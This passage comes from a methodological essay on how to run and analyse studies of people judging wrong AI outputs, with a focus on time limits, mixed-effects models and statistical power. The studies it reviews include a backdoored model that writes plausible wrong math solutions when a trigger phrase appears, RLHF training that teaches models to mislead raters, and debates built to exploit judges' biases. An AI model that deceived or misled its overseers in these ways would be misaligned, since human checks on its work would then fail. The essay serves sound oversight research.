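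The three-minute result holds for a company that can spend only three minutes on each output, because more errors do get through in longer outputs. But the cause is a shortage of reading time, and the remedy may be shorter answers or more staff. Raters who reject every output they haven't finished reading would instead wrongly reject more long outputs, so the instructions must specify what to do when time runs out.

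The timing of the help also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw an AI's input before deciding than when they saw it after making a first decision. In earlier work it describes, giving people less time to revise a first decision usually made them rely on the AI less, but giving them less time before that decision did not consistently make them rely on it more.

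### Thirty seconds to judge a solution

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a much tighter time limit in *DecepChain*. They trained small language models to write plausible but wrong solutions to math problems whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Fifteen people with degrees in technical subjects each judged 150 solutions in random order, choosing "Trust" or "Don't Trust" within 30 seconds (the instruction sheet said 20). The researchers told them to skim, go with their first instinct and not base their verdict on whether the answer was correct.

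Averaged over six sets of problems, people trusted 72% of the deceptive solutions, 86% of those from a normally trained model, and 48% of those from an older method that often inserts obvious nonsense. Shen and colleagues argue that the time limit is realistic because users rarely know the right answer and typically glance at a response before deciding whether to use it. They say that giving people unlimited time and asking them to find errors would no longer represent that situation.

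This is a good argument if the question is what casual users believe. Paid evaluators may be rushed too, and a study that gives them an hour per output could miss everyday failures. But in oversight, people usually have to decide whether an answer is correct, and these raters had instructions to trust clear reasoning even when it led to a wrong number. So their 72% measures how plausible the solutions look, and it can't show how many errors the same people would have caught if they had tried. Thirty seconds is also too short to work through many competition problems, let alone to read an assistant's comments on them. Wen and colleagues, who did ask about correctness, allowed 3 minutes for questions and 10 for programs.

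Shen and colleagues also tested a three-minute limit with five new participants. Average trust in the deceptive solutions rose to 86%, almost the same as the 88% for normal ones. Trust in the solutions with obvious nonsense also rose, from 48% to 64%, which suggests that the new participants were more lenient, not that the extra time made deception more convincing. If leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 11 points, as in an earlier example, the averages of groups of 15 and 5 would typically differ by about 6 points for that reason alone. Isolating the effect of time would require the same raters to judge under both limits.

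Judging 150 solutions at 30 seconds each can take up to 75 minutes. The medical experiment with the steepest decline also had a long session and limited time per case. Random order protects the comparison between the three kinds of solution, but fatigue may still have changed the overall level of trust.

### Which limit should a study use?

A single fixed limit is easy to run and reflects a fixed budget, but it mixes the effects of length and persuasiveness. A limit proportional to length keeps the time per word constant, so any remaining trend is more likely to come from the errors themselves. However, checking the strong policy in the example would then take three times as long, so the study should report minutes per output next to the false acceptance rate. The assisted arm also needs extra time for reading the help.

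Raters with unlimited time can slow down for difficult outputs, and the experimenter can record how long they take. But many speed up as they work. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' study, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, although this speedup did not coincide with the fall in agreement. Recorded time is also hard to interpret because raters linger over outputs that already look suspicious. Comparing quick and slow judgments therefore doesn't show what effect more time would have had, and adjusting the trend for recorded time can introduce a new bias.

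Assigning two or more time limits at random avoids that problem. One limit can match the time real evaluators have, and another can be long enough to read the longest output and the assistant's comments. If false acceptance with assistance rises with capability only under the shorter limit, too little reading time is the likely cause. If it rises equally under both, the errors are harder to catch.

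When sampling error dominates, detecting a difference in slope between two time limits takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a single slope of the same size. Using the same policies under both limits reduces this number somewhat, because scatter that affects both equally cancels. UK AISI lists whether giving raters more time helps overall as an open question, because raters who take longer also make fewer judgments.

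## What statistical model fits such data?

At the end of the experiment, the analyst has a table with one row per judgment of a wrong output. Each row records whether the rater accepted the output, how capable the policy was, whether the rater had help, how far into the session the judgment came, and which rater, item and checkpoint were involved. A logistic mixed-effects model uses all of these columns at once. (Judgments of correct outputs can go into a second model of the same form, which estimates false rejection.)

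### One term at a time

Let P be the probability that a rater accepts a wrong output. A straight line for P itself could run below 0% or above 100%, so logistic regression fits the line in log-odds:

log-odds of P = β0 + β1x

Here x is capability, β1 is its slope, and h is 0 without assistance and 1 with it. The term β2h shifts the line for assisted raters without changing its slope, which assumes that assistance has the same benefit in log-odds for every policy. The interaction term β3xh removes that assumption by allowing different slopes for assisted and unassisted raters. The last average effect is β4t, where t is the position in the session, from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the end.

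The random terms describe how individual raters, items and checkpoints deviate from these averages. The software assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution and estimates its spread. The full model is:

log-odds of P = β0 + β1x + β2h + β3xh + β4t
+ (r0 + r1x + r2h + r3xh) for the rater
+ (i0 + i1h) for the item
+ (c0 + c1h) for the checkpoint

A rater's r0 is their general leniency toward wrong outputs, and the other three terms are how that rater responds to stronger policies, to help, and to the two combined. A checkpoint's c0 is the policy's distance from the trend line, and c1 is the difference between the effect of help on acceptance of its errors and the usual effect at that level of capability. Checkpoints and items have no slope for x because each belongs to a single level of capability.

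In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the same model is:

```
glmer(accept ~ x*h + t + (1 + x*h | rater)
      + (1 + h | item) + (1 + h | checkpoint),
      family = binomial)
```

The expression x*h stands for x, h and their product, and 1 stands for the intercept. The formula has to match the design. If each rater works in only one arm, the rater term becomes (1 + x | rater). If each output gets only one judgment, the formula omits the item term, because the data can't distinguish an unusually misleading output from chance in a single judgment.

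### From coefficients to percentage points

In the running example, false acceptance rises from 20% to 50% without help and from 10% to 35% with it. If we ignore the random terms, the coefficients are β0 = −1.39, β1 = 1.39, β2 = −0.81 and β3 = 0.19.

| Quantity, in log-odds | Coefficients | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend without help | β1 | 1.39 |
| Trend with help (divergence if positive) | β1 + β3 | 1.58 |
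| Benefit at capability x | −(β2 + β3x) | 0.81 at x = 0, 0.62 at x = 1 |
| Trend in the benefit | −β3 | −0.19 |

The test for divergence uses the assisted slope, β1 + β3, but the standard output lists the two coefficients separately. The easiest way to get the assisted slope and its standard error is to refit the model with h coded as 0 with help and 1 without, so that the coefficient on x is the assisted slope.

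As shown earlier, the benefit in this example shrinks in log-odds but grows in percentage points, so the analyst has to convert the results back to probabilities using P = 1/(1 + e^−L), where L is the log-odds. Applying this formula to the fixed coefficients alone gives the rate for a typical rater, output and policy, which is not the average rate. Suppose the variation across raters, items and checkpoints has a combined standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds. If the typical assisted rate rises from 10% to 35%, the average rate rises from about 15% to 38%, because the unusually misleading outputs raise a low average more than the unusually obvious ones lower it.

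Since training and vetting depend on the average, the analyst should simulate many raters, items and checkpoints from the fitted distributions, calculate P for each, and average the results. Doing this in both arms at x = 0 and x = 1 gives four rates. Subtracting the rate at x = 0 from the rate at x = 1 in each arm gives that arm's trend in percentage points. Repeating the calculation with many plausible sets of coefficients gives the confidence intervals.

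### What happens when a random term is missing

Suppose the assisted false acceptance rate doesn't depend on capability, but the checkpoints' true rates scatter around a flat line with a standard deviation of 5 points. Raters judge 1,000 wrong outputs from each of four evenly spaced checkpoints, with rates near 50%. Without the checkpoint terms, the regression treats the data as 4,000 independent tests of the trend. The slope's estimated standard error is then 2.1 points, while its true standard error is 7.0, and 55% of such studies find a significant trend where none exists. With only 250 judgments per checkpoint, 29% would.

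Omitting c1, the checkpoint's help term, can make the benefit appear to have a trend when it has none. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with the same structure. Each of 24 units belonged to one of two groups, as each checkpoint has one capability, and was observed under two conditions, as raters judge each checkpoint with and without help. There was no true interaction between group and condition, but models that let units differ only in their general level found one in 17% of experiments with four observations per unit and condition, 27% with eight, and 40% with sixteen. Letting the effect of the condition vary between units reduced the rate to about 6%.

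Barr's rule is to include a random slope for the highest-order combination of factors that vary within a unit. If raters judge every checkpoint in both arms, that combination is xh, so testing whether the benefit grows requires the random slope r3. The simpler slopes r1 and r2 are not enough. In a second set of simulations, models with both simple slopes but not the combined one gave false positives in 10% to 24% of experiments, more than models with no slopes.

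If the statistical model does not let the effect of policy capability vary between raters, a few people's behavior can look like a general finding. Suppose ten assisted raters each judge 50 wrong outputs from a weak policy and 50 from a strong one. Eight raters accept 20% from both, while the other two accept 20% from the weak policy and 80% from the strong one. The average rise is 12 points. Pooling all the judgments puts that rise 4.4 standard errors from zero. Treating each rater's rise as one observation puts it about 1.5 standard errors from zero, because this accounts for the chance that another ten raters would include none who are so easily persuaded, or four.

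### Should the model include every random term?

In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), Barr, Levy and colleagues argue that an analysis meant to test a hypothesis should use the *maximal* model, which includes every random term the design allows. In their simulations, 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items, each item appeared in both conditions, and the true effect was zero. Models with only random intercepts, which let people and items differ in their general level but not in their response to the condition, found a significant effect 44% to 50% of the time, more often than a traditional analysis that ignored differences between items. Maximal models found one about 6% of the time. Steen and Markert followed this advice in their study of machine-written summaries, letting annotators differ in how harsh they were and in which system they preferred.

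Barr and colleagues also object to using tests on the data to choose which terms to keep in the model. Experimenters design studies to detect average effects, so the data are often too weak to detect real differences in how people respond, and a test will then discard terms that belong in the model. Analysts also have many choices to make, such as the order of the tests and the threshold for each, and could make them in their own favor.

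One objection to including so many random terms is that the data often can't support them. A group of q random terms that may all correlate has q(q + 1)/2 variances and correlations to estimate, which in the model above means ten for raters, three for items and three for checkpoints. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three factors, for which the maximal model has 72 such parameters. The software took 39,004 steps to reach an answer. The estimates looked reasonable, but four of the eight dimensions of variation for people and five of the eight for items accounted for essentially all of the estimated variance. A much smaller model led to the same conclusions about the average effects.

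Bates and colleagues argue that when such a model fails to converge, meaning the software can't find a solution, the usual cause is too little data for the model's complexity rather than a poor algorithm. Another warning sign is a *singular fit*, in which the software estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1.

Unneeded terms also reduce statistical power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in two conditions, where the condition had the same effect on every person and item. The maximal model detected the true effect 36% of the time and the intercepts-only model 46%. The maximal model was also too strict, producing false positives in 3.0% of experiments instead of the intended 5%. When a test chose the model, it picked simple models if the effect varied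 little across people and items, and the maximal model if it varied a lot. Choosing this way gave more power than always using the maximal model, with a similar rate of false positives. Barr and colleagues had also seen a loss of power in such simulations, but considered it negligible.

Both sides agree that leaving out a large random slope is dangerous. For an oversight study, the approach should depend on the term. With dozens of raters and hundreds of outputs, the data can help show whether a rater or item slope is needed, so the approach of Matuschek and colleagues is reasonable. But five checkpoints are too few to determine whether policies scatter. If the true scatter is 5 points and each checkpoint has 200 assisted judgments with rates near 50%, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the scatter in 54% of studies, and a test at the 20% level, which Matuschek and colleagues used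 for choosing models, would miss it in 33%. In about a third of studies, maximum likelihood, which lme4 uses to fit logistic models, would estimate the scatter as exactly zero, and the model would behave as if it had no checkpoint term.

The checkpoint terms should therefore stay whatever the data suggest. If the model doesn't converge, the correlations between random terms are the safest thing to drop first. In the simulations by Barr and colleagues, models without them had the same false positive rate as maximal models. This works only if the analyst codes help as −0.5 and 0.5. With 0 and 1, removing the correlations forces the estimated scatter to be at least as large with help as without it. (The assisted slope is then β1 + β3/2.)

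The analyst should fix the order of any further cuts to the statistical model before seeing the data. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, did this and planned to cut random slopes for interactions first. That order would be wrong for a test of whether the benefit grows, because it would first remove the slope that the test depends on.

### Corrections for few checkpoints

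A model with the checkpoint term can still give too many false positives, because the usual test treats the estimated scatter among checkpoints as if it were known exactly. In the medical trials discussed earlier, the clinics, or *clusters*, correspond to checkpoints. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that with six clusters, uncorrected mixed models gave false positives in 8.4% to 8.6% of simulated trials instead of 5%. The false positive rate is higher when most of the variation comes from scatter among checkpoints. Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared distances from the line by the number of checkpoints, K, instead of K − 2, so it underestimates the scatter. With five checkpoints and very many judgments, about 23% of studies would find a trend when there is none.

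For continuous outcomes, the standard remedies start with restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which corrects the divisor in the variance estimate. The Satterthwaite method then estimates the degrees of freedom from the uncertainty in that estimate and replaces the normal distribution with the matching t distribution. The Kenward-Roger method does the same and also enlarges the standard error. Even these corrections can fail with only four clusters. In *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes*, they improved the coverage of 95% intervals in one type of model, but it remained below 95%. In another type, Kenward-Roger was so conservative that it eliminated almost all false positives but also much of the power.

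Logistic models are harder still, because the most common way of fitting them has no equivalent of REML. In *Denominator df in glmer*, a mailing-list reply, Bolker (2018) recalls from a textbook that Kenward-Roger seems to work fairly well for such models, despite little theoretical justification. But Kenward-Roger requires a fitting method called pseudo-likelihood, which lme4 doesn't use. The documentation for *dof_KR*, a function in the R package glmmTMB, warns against applying Kenward-Roger to models fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood.

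Simulations with yes-or-no outcomes favor a simpler rule, which is to use K − 2 degrees of freedom for K clusters. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, found that Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger were very conservative with fewer than 30 clusters. The simpler rule kept false positives near 5% with as few as ten clusters and had more power when cluster sizes varied. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, reached a similar conclusion for 8 to 30 clusters, provided the analyst fits the logistic model by a restricted form of pseudo-likelihood.

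These trials compared two groups of clusters, but K − 2 also applies to a line across checkpoints, which likewise has two parameters. Software that assigns degrees of freedom automatically may still use the wrong number for the trend in the benefit. The rule that Li and Redden recommend gives an effect that varies within a cluster a much larger number, based on individual observations. The product of capability and help varies within a checkpoint, so the analyst should set K − 2 by hand.

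Another option is the *parametric bootstrap*, which Halekoh and Højsgaard's *pbkrtest* provides for lme4's logistic models. It simulates many datasets from a model fitted without the trend, analyzes each one, and counts how often a trend as strong as the observed one appears. But if the fitted scatter among policies is zero, the simulated policies will have no scatter either, and the result will be too optimistic.

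### One estimate per checkpoint

A much simpler analysis avoids most of these problems. The analyst calculates one assisted false acceptance rate for each checkpoint, fits a straight line through those rates, and tests its slope with K − 2 degrees of freedom. For trials with few clusters, Thompson and colleagues recommend the equivalent analysis, which gives every cluster the same weight. That version controlled the false positive rate in more than 97% of their scenarios.

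Take five evenly spaced checkpoints with 200 assisted judgments each and measured rates of 14%, 11%, 29%, 24% and 38%:

| Analysis | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 judgments as independent | 24.4 points | 3.7 | 17 to 32 |
| One rate per checkpoint | 24.4 | 7.8 | −0.5 to 49 |

Both analyses give the same slope, but the slope looks overwhelming in the first and just misses significance in the second. The same method works for the benefit, using the difference between the two arms at each checkpoint instead of the assisted rate. The results are already in percentage points. If the mixed model gives a much narrower interval than this check, it has probably estimated the checkpoint scatter as close to zero.

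The check can still miss differences between raters. If the same people judge every checkpoint and happen to be more easily persuaded by strong policies than most people are, the line tilts but the points lie no further from it, so their distances from the line don't reveal the error. The analyst can fit a separate slope for each rater to see how much the slopes vary. In the earlier example with 20 raters, this variation contributed 3.4 points, which would raise the standard error here from 7.8 to about 8.5.

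Averaging works only with some study designs. Steen and Markert point out that if annotators can judge as many samples as they like, it is hard to reduce the data to independent averages afterward.

### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that states which values of each parameter are plausible before the data come in, and updates it with the data. For an oversight study, reasonable priors in log-odds might be:

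| Parameter | Prior | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes and effect of help | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | A slope of 1.5 takes a rate of 10% to 33% |
| Checkpoint scatter | Positive half of a normal curve, scale 0.4 | Most likely below 7 points near a rate of 50%, rarely above 19 |
| Spread of rater responses | The same shape, scale 0.5 | Allows for a standard deviation of 11 to 15 points near a rate of 50% |

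The main advantage is that the analysis averages over all plausible amounts of scatter instead of relying on one estimate, which may be zero. Each draw from the updated distribution also gives a complete set of rates, so the analyst can easily calculate other quantities, such as the probability that assisted false acceptance rises by more than 10 points.

With five checkpoints, however, the prior on scatter strongly affects the answer. In an earlier example, the interval for the slope extended 25 points either way when the scatter had to be estimated from the study's own data, and 15 points when it was known. Using a prior gives an interval between the two, depending on how narrow the prior is. The analyst should state the priors in advance, base the one on scatter on earlier evidence, and repeat the analysis with its scale halved and doubled. Vague priors do not fix an overly complex model.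 Bates and colleagues found that a model can have more random terms than the data support even in a Bayesian analysis with uninformative or weakly informative priors.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) is a recent example of the approach, a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices estimated how likely it was that images showed cancerous white blood cells. They judged 100 images before practicing with an AI system's predictions and 120 afterward, without its help. The system was right 94% of the time. One group saw its predictions as cautious probabilities, another as more confident probabilities, and a third as plain categories.

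The analysis used Bayesian linear and logistic regressions with random terms for participants and images. The participant terms account for similarities among one person's judgments, and the image terms account for some cells being harder to classify. The key comparison was an interaction, like β3, which measures how much more performance changed from before to after in one group than in another. Accuracy rose by 2.6, 3.8 and 3.0 points in the three groups, and each interval excluded zero. But the intervals for the differences between these gains all included zero, so there was no clear evidence that any display taught people to classify cells better than the others. The displays did differ in their effect on how well people's stated probabilities matched their accuracy. This match improved only in the group that saw cautious probabilities.

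All three displays came from the same AI system, so the statistical model could not include a term for differences between systems. Its intervals apply to new participants and new images, but not to another equally accurate system.

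## Could the studies with one or two models have shown a trend?

Many experiments on human oversight tested only one or two models, which is too few to show a trend. They still provide much of the evidence on how people judge wrong AI outputs, and several were large in other ways.

### One model before and after training

Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring a rise in false acceptance. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback in three settings. Two used questions about a long passage, each with a different reward model, and the third used programming problems. In each setting, people judged outputs from both versions of the model on 250 questions without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs.

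| Setting | False acceptance before training | After training | Rise | Raters who made more errors after training | p-value across raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points | 71% | 0.003 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 90% | 0.049 |

The p-values come from a check on rater variance. Wen and colleagues wanted to rule out having recruited a few gullible people by chance, so they calculated each rater's error rate on both policies and tested whether the average change was zero. This correctly treats each rater as one observation, although the error rates include wrongly rejected outputs as well as wrongly accepted ones. With only ten programmers, the result barely reached significance.

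The raters didn't put in less effort after the policy's training either. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On the programs, they spent 558 seconds per output after training, up from 540 before, and wrote slightly more test cases.

The false acceptance rates are calculated on the questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 per setting. With one judgment per output, a 24-point rise has a standard error of about 7 points, and a study of this size would detect it 94% of the time. That is enough to tell whether two particular policies differ.

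The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't help estimate a slope against capability. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, so the two policies have almost the same capability if accuracy is the measure. The study measured the effect of one kind of training, and an additional test suggests that this differs from the effect of capability. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and raters judged their outputs on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, but false acceptance rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Nobody in the study had AI assistance, so it has no data on F1 or on the assistance benefit.

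### A precise measurement of an odd policy

The similar rises in all three settings make it less likely that the result was a fluke of one training run. But the two question settings started from the same model, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training setup cut off text in all three. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a check with GPT-4o, which suggested that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input left out the passage entirely. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming setting, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

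A policy that cannot find the right answer can only earn more reward by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used the general reward model, reward and accuracy rose together. Because they had also changed the base model, they put the truncation back to test its effect alone. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Truncation therefore explains why the models learned so little, but probably not all of the original result.

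Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they think the flaws probably inflated the reported effects. Without a new human study, nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired policy's wrong answers.

The human measurements may be sound: people accepted about 70% of one trained policy's wrong answers. But other policies, trained more normally, might not have a similar rate, which would be an extreme case of checkpoint scatter. If policies scatter by 5 points, the standard error of the 24-point rise grows from 7 points to 10. If they scatter by 10 points, it grows to 16, and the rise is no longer significant.

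### Thousands of judgments and two assistants

Shi and colleagues collected far more data. Their 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, or three judgments per item in each of three arms. In one arm, raters worked alone. In another, they saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the third, Google's Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in its high-confidence answers.

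Candidate answers hardly changed raters' overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. The subtasks had a similar effect, as described earlier. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters seldom found the right one. On a set of lie-detection tasks, only 11% of those who picked a listed candidate chose correctly.

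Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. If the choice of items were the only source of error, the 16-point fall would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Sample size is therefore not the main worry here, but there are several others.

The published intervals come from resampling questions, so they leave out differences between raters. On the plans for AI agents, eleven people made all 1,920 unassisted judgments, or about 175 each. If two judgments by the same person correlate at 0.05, as in an earlier example, the 1,920 carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

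The arms also ran as separate recruitment rounds, and the records don't establish that people were assigned to them at random, so Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational. Each kind of help came from a different model because the budget did not cover testing both kinds with both models. An advantage of one arm over the other could therefore come from the kind of help or from the model.

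Shi and colleagues caught two mistakes that show how easily this kind of comparison goes wrong. Ratings from before their platform existed had ended up in the unassisted arm, which gave it about seven votes per question on one benchmark, while the assisted arms had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this difference alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another benchmark, the software that read people's answers discarded 26% of the unassisted responses because of their formatting, but fewer than 0.1% of those in the subtask arm. A study that collects ten checkpoints over several months would have many more chances for such mistakes, and a mistake that affected only the later checkpoints would look like a trend.

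Incorrect labels are a further concern, since Shi and colleagues required only that at least 90% of a benchmark's labels be correct. If a benchmark barely met that requirement and Sonnet scored its average of 65% on it, about a fifth of the Sonnet answers marked wrong would actually be correct.

The study gives little basis for estimating a slope, because its two models have nearly equal accuracy (65% for Sonnet and 63% for Gemini) and each was paired with a different kind of help. The unassisted raters answered the questions themselves without seeing any model's output, so anyone with the data could compare their answers with the mistakes of any number of models without collecting more human judgments. That would show whether stronger models fail on questions that people also find hard, but not how often people accept a wrong answer when a model presents it.

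### Can separate studies form a trend?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used one model, GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 raters. The model was wrong on about 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions discussed earlier. Raters who saw its two leading answers gained 17.4 points on the questions it got right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points on those it got wrong (p = 0.213).

The paper interprets this as overreliance, meaning that people benefit from the model's good answers and learn nothing from its bad ones. But this interpretation relies on one gain being significant and the other not, which is the mistake Data Colada warns about. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 6 and 4 points for the two gains. The gains differ by 12 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so the difference is not significant.

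Between them, this study and the one by Shi and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong, candidate answers changed people's accuracy by about +5 points with GPT-5-mini and −16 points with Sonnet. The interval around the +5 runs from about −3 to 14, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Plotted on the same graph, these results might seem to show that assistance becomes harmful as models improve.

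However, only the earlier study selected questions on which the model was unsure. The studies also used different tasks and raters, and one showed two candidates while the other showed three. Any of these differences could account for the 21-point gap, and two data points can't separate their effects from that of capability. The comparison does suggest that the effect of assistance can vary by about 20 points between reasonable designs. To measure a slope, an experimenter has to keep the tasks and the form of help the same for every policy.

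### A well-powered null result

To choose a sample size, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) simulated the experiment in *Confirmation Bias* and found that 106 participants would give 90% power to detect an improvement of four correct answers out of 48, about 8 percentage points. They then recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, researched the topic online for about 20 minutes, and stated how likely each option was. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

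The research questions had little or no benefit. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the reported standard deviations, is about −3 to +1 points. This excludes the 8-point improvement the study was designed to find, so the result is evidence against a benefit of that size, not just a failure to detect one.

In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it themselves, even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the research questions for the wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson in the right direction.

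These results concern one model, GPT-4, which gave twelve wrong answers. The 106 participants each judged all twelve, making 1,272 judgments, but a false acceptance rate from these data depends heavily on which twelve errors GPT-4 happened to make. In the mixed-effects regression that Recchia and colleagues fitted, the standard deviation in log-odds was 0.85 across questions and only 0.29 across people. If the twelve errors varied as much as the questions did, they would add about 6 percentage points to the standard error of a rate near 50%, however many people judged them. A comparison of GPT-4 with a second model that also made twelve errors would then reliably detect only differences of 24 percentage points or more.

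*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a language model. The experiment had 85% power to detect a small difference (0.2 standard deviations) between these people's accuracy and the model's own. People scored 69%, significantly less than the 75% the model scored alone. Those who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%. The arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but it was wrong in only about a quarter of the 768 judgments.

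### When a benefit depends on what people already know

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 study in which people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On 399 factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Participants did best when they hadn't consulted it at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on questions about long stories.

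Their explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise went along with the model. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. But if the explanation is right, the benefit would shrink as models improve.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and people know the answer to 30% of the questions it gets wrong. People who follow this strategy score 72%, a gain of 12 points over the model, and accept 70% of its errors. Now suppose a stronger model is right on 90% of questions, and people know the answer to only 5% of the questions it gets wrong. They score 90.5%, a gain of half a point, and accept 95% of its errors. An experimenter who tested only the weaker model would report a large gain from teamwork and could not tell that it would nearly disappear with the stronger one.

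### Many judges and four stories

Debate is a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's argument was designed to exploit a bias by anchoring the reader on an early claim, committing logical fallacies, using jargon, or being longer.

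The study was large enough to test its main hypothesis but too small to answer its follow-up questions. Across all four devices, judgments shifted by 8.6 points toward the side that used one, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The shifts for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant. This is expected, because each device had about a quarter of the manipulated debates and so an interval about twice as wide. Even if every device truly shifted judgments by 8.6 points, a test of any one device would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

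The number of stories is a bigger limitation, because all 68 debates came from only four. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). But the speaking order was fixed within each story, with the true accuser speaking first in two and second in the other two. The same gap would appear if the two stories where the true accuser spoke first were easier. The regression treats the 369 judges as independent evidence, but this question has only four independent observations, one per story. A study with two weak and two strong policies would have the same problem, however many people took part.

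Liu and colleagues changed the instructions for writing the arguments but not the strength of the debaters, so the debates can't show the effect of capability. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so the average shift doesn't show how often persuasive tricks arise in ordinary training.

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

A statistically significant result from a low-powered study can mislead in two ways. It can exaggerate the size of an effect, which is called a *Type M* (magnitude) *error*, or get its direction wrong, which is called a *Type S* (sign) *error*. Both become more common as power falls, because only an unusually large estimate can pass the significance test.

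*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* contains an extreme case. Choosing between the human and the AI answer for each question gave an accuracy 0.4 points higher than the AI alone on 952 questions, and the paper puts its power to detect such an effect at 5.4%. That figure fits a comparison of two independent groups of 952 questions. If the true gain is 0.4 points, an estimate would have to exceed 4 points to be significant in that comparison. The significant estimates would average about 5 points in size, twelve times the truth, and 29% of them would have the wrong sign. (A paired test would have more power, because the combined system simply used the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions.)

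A study of trends would have the same problem. Suppose someone repeated the experiment by Wen and colleagues with an assisted arm, and collected 100 judgments of wrong outputs from each policy in each arm. With the true rates of the running example, the study would have a 99% chance of detecting the rise in assisted false acceptance but only a 9% chance of detecting the growth in the benefit. Significant estimates of that growth would average about 20 points, when the true growth is 5, and about 6% of these estimates would show the benefit shrinking.

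Recchia and colleagues nearly made an error of this kind. They had announced in advance that they would recruit participants in two waves. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received research questions did significantly worse on all three main measures. In the second wave of 39, they did about as well as the others, and the difference across both waves was not significant. If recruitment had stopped after the first wave, the paper would probably have reported that AI guidance harms oversight. The guidance may still do a little harm, since in a mixed-effects model of both waves, guided participants improved slightly less over the course of each question.

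### Why did these studies use so few models?

The simplest reason these studies used only one or two models is that they weren't designed to find a trend. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could make a model more misleading, which only requires comparing one model before and after training. Recchia and colleagues asked whether a simple form of help was better than just reading the model's answer. Testing more models would have left fewer judgments for each and weakened that comparison.

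Checkpoints also take a lot of time and hardware to make. Each training run by Chandna and colleagues took about eight high-end graphics processors for three days. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the machines, so ten runs would have taken well over a month. Using existing models avoids the training but still requires raters' time. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the online research alone took about 16 hours per participant, or 1,700 hours in total. Repeating it with ten models would take 17,000 hours.

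Limited budgets only partly explain why these studies used so few models. Shi and colleagues could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the method without any more judgments, by having Sonnet provide each kind of help on half of the items and Gemini on the other half. The standard errors would have grown by about 40%, an acceptable increase for a study of that size. Similarly, an experimenter with 35,000 judgments could have spread them over ten or more models. The large studies had enough human labor to test for a trend, but they used it to cover more items and types of task.

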